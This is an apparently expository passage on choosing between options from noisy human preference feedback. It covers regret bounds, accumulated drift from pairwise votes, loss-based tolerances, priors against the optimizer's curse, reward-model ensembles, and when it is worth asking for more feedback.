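Smaller gaps can lead to a larger total loss, because the better option takes longer to identify. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) proves that a system that knows both the gap, Δ, and the better option's average reward can keep its expected total loss below Δ + 16/Δ, however long it runs. This limit is 17 for a gap of 1 and about 160 for a gap of 0.1. No method can avoid a loss that grows as 1/Δ, although over T decisions the loss cannot exceed ΔT.

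Bubeck and colleagues prove that the lower the guaranteed limit on a method's losses during its trials, the more it may lose from its final choice, because it rarely tries the options that look worse. They contrast a trial for a severe disease, where every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers, with tests of a skin cream, where only the product that finally goes on sale matters.

Small losses can also accumulate over successive updates. Suppose a developer tests each proposed change to a system with 100 votes against the current version and keeps it if it wins. If four in five proposals make the system worse by 0.1 and the rest improve it by 0.1, the system gets worse by about 0.011 per proposal on average. After 200 proposals it is about 2.2 worse, although every accepted version won its vote. A handful of votes comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the decline.

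Some training methods work entirely by small steps. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying propose one that repeatedly compares a system with a slightly altered copy and moves towards whichever wins the majority. If the two differ too little in average reward, chance differences in the examples shown can hide which is better. Larger alterations make the difference easier to see but are a less reliable guide to which small step would help. Larger batches of examples also help, if evaluators can judge them accurately.

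### Setting the tolerance by what people lose

The simplest solution to these problems is to accept any option within a tolerance of the best. This works only if the tolerance is based on how much people will lose when the system is in use, not on how close the options in each training pair looked.

In the treatment example, keeping the expected loss below a month of healthy life takes about 1,700 answers when the noise scale is ten years. For the scheduling assistant, when plans differ by five hours, keeping the loss below 0.1 takes about 116,000 answers on pairs that differ by three minutes, but about 290 on pairs that differ by an hour. If a system will repeat a decision 10,000 times and its total loss must not exceed 100, the tolerance for each decision is 0.01.

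### Keeping more than one reward function in play

A learner can also keep a range of plausible reward functions, each with a probability, instead of a single best estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction for the optimizer's curse. The learner combines each estimate with a prior expectation and chooses the option with the highest combined estimate. If the prior expectations are right, the chosen option will not, on average, turn out worse than that estimate.

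Ben-Haim asks where those expectations are supposed to come from. In the example with ten plans, the highest estimate averages about 0.54. Suppose past experience suggests that new plans are usually worth about −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner should then move only a fifth of the way from −1 to the estimate, which gives −0.69, so it should keep the existing arrangement. If it had wrongly expected new plans to be worth 0, the same method would have given 0.11, and it would have switched.

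Uncertainty is also of little use to a system that must choose at once and maximises expected reward. It would pick the option with the higher average reward across the range of reward functions, so it would make the same choice if it had kept only the average. The range matters if the system can choose a safer option, postpone the decision or ask a person.

The usual way to represent uncertainty in reward models is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation, since a high score may be wrong when the models disagree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, and adds that developers typically train only one reward model per domain because of the cost. Models trained on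 the same comparisons can also make the same mistake, and comparing their scores won't reveal it.

### Asking again when the answer matters

A system that can ask for more feedback should do so when the answer could change a costly decision. Suppose its uncertainty about the gap follows a normal distribution with mean m, which is zero or more, and standard deviation v. Without further information it picks the option that seems better, and it loses only if the gap is really negative. Learning the true gap would therefore save, on average,

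$$v\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac mv\right)-\frac mv\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac mv\right)\right]$$

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. If 100 answers have given an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, and the learner knew nothing beforehand, this comes to 0.04.

For one choice of restaurant, knowing which option is better is worth 0.04, too little to justify another question. If the system will repeat the choice 10,000 times, that knowledge is worth about 400. For the scheduling assistant, when plans differ by five hours, the same answers give an estimated difference in value of 10 with a standard error of 20, so knowing which plan is better is worth about 4 for a single decision.

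The system needs the penalty for asking a question in the same units as the reward, and someone has to be available to answer before the decision takes effect. The new answers also have to be informative. If people misjudge a treatment because they all believe the same false claim, asking them again will only reinforce the error, so the system should ask someone better informed.

Above all, the system must have kept track of its uncertainty. Two plans can have the same estimated value because they are equally good or because the system has almost no information about how they differ. Finding out which plan is better is worth about 0.08 if the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.2, and about 8 if it is 20. A system that stores only its best estimates would treat both cases as the same tie and never request feedback.
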